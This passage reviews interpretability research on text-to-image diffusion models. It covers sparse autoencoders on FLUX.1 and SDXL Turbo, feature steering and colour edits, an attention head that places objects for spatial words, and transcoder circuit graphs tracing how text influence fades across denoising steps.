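SAEs needed more adjustment in FLUX.1 than in SDXL Turbo. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained them on the residual stream of FLUX.1 (*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, 2025), and more than 99% of the features were dead. Most of the variation in the stream lay along a few dozen directions, and the SAEs used their capacity on those. Rescaling all directions to the same variance before training reduced the share of dead features to under 30%. Surkov and colleagues had trained their SAEs on what a block adds to the stream, which may have avoided some of the difficulty.

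With this correction, the SAE features scored as easier to interpret than MLP neurons on an automatic test, though a few neurons also scored very highly. Adding a feature to the stream changed the image only when the prompt was related to that feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details, and adding a feature at every step produced visible artifacts.

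*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 150 SAEs on two other diffusion transformers that generate images in one step. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input almost perfectly without having found many features, especially if the variance is as concentrated as it is in FLUX.1.

They also tested whether a text query can find a useful feature. For each feature, a program collects the 64 image patches that activate it most and averages their vectors from SigLIP 2's image encoder. To make a dress red, the program subtracts the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" and picks the feature whose average best matches the difference. The researchers then add that feature only to the patches that show the dress.

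Across 1,000 cases, adding a single feature achieved on average 69% to 82% of the improvement from a reference method that could use the activations of an already edited picture. These figures are probably too high, because SigLIP 2 both selected the features and judged the results, and the researchers reported the strength with the highest score for each picture. In the two SANA models they tested, adding single features only to the object changed the rest of the picture more than the reference method did. Attention can carry a change in one patch to all the others, so restricting an edit to one region doesn't keep its effects there.

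### A head that places objects

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies how a diffusion transformer with cross-attention follows spatial instructions with words such as "above". One attention head in an early layer passes most of the information from the relation word to the image tokens of the first object, and a few heads do this for the second object.

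The researchers then analyzed the head's query-key weights with the method Elhage and colleagues developed for language models. For "above", the match between the position embeddings and the word is strongest at the top of the image and weakens smoothly toward the bottom. The head marks the region where the first object belongs, and later heads use this mark to place the object.

Both sides of the product are known in advance here, unlike in an ordinary ViT, because one is a word and the other is a position in the grid. The same approach would be much harder to use on a head that connects two patches by their content.

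### Circuits in FLUX.1

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced circuits through FLUX.1 with transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLP blocks that others had tried on CLIP. It trained one for each stream in the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder also receives the time step, an idea from *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), which had used it in SAEs. Without the time step, the text transcoders made twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

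Since an image generator has no class score, Mazur and colleagues start from a feature, such as one for cat eyes, at a single position and denoising step. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation, so the remaining calculation is linear for a fixed set of active features. The feature's input then splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the original tokens. Computing a graph of these contributions takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU.

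For 20 image features, they built a graph at each of four steps. The share of contributions from the text stream fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. The image's share should be low at the start, when the image is still noise, so they also tested the text's effect directly. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the shift away from text went only about halfway, with 36% of contributions still coming from the text at the end.

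The graphs also led to edits that a search for single features would probably miss. When a prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. In the graph for a feature that responds to red regions, text features associated with stop signs push towards red and outweigh the word "white". Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature along with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three on eight prompts with 30 pictures each. An annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced each one.

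| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| With the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The 5.4-point difference between the last two rows in producing the right colour is not statistically significant. The graph's advantage is that it destroys fewer objects. It destroyed the object in all 30 pictures for the blue strawberry prompt, but in only about three of the other 210. Mazur and colleagues suggest that redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

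Another graph contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone turned the dog into a cat in one of 36 pictures, reversing the text feature alone did so in none, and doing both did so in 13. Mazur and colleagues point out that the combined edit used different strengths from the single ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the text feature's effect. These edits also multiplied feature activations by −20 to −80, far outside their normal range.

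### What changes between denoising steps

Surkov and colleagues found that much the same features stay active across most of SDXL's steps, while Mazur and colleagues found that the connections into a feature change greatly. Both can be true, since a cat feature could draw first on the word "cat" and then on the partly formed cat in the picture. But the two results come from different models and methods, and nobody has checked both in the same generator.

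Other work suggests that the features' roles change too. According to Mazur and colleagues, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the first denoising steps set the composition and the middle steps set the style. When SDXL Turbo generates an image in one step, its composition and style blocks run in the same order. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for all of a U-Net's attention blocks and denoising steps, so researchers can follow a concept from one block's features to another's. This is difficult with a separate dictionary for each block or step, because a feature in one dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the next.

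The circuits are incomplete. For image features in FLUX.1, earlier features account for 46% of the input that a simplified graph is meant to explain, and errors account for another 30%. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. The graphs also leave out the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, which process every edit before it reaches the picture. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show that information about a stop sign reached a certain patch, but not why that patch attended to the words.
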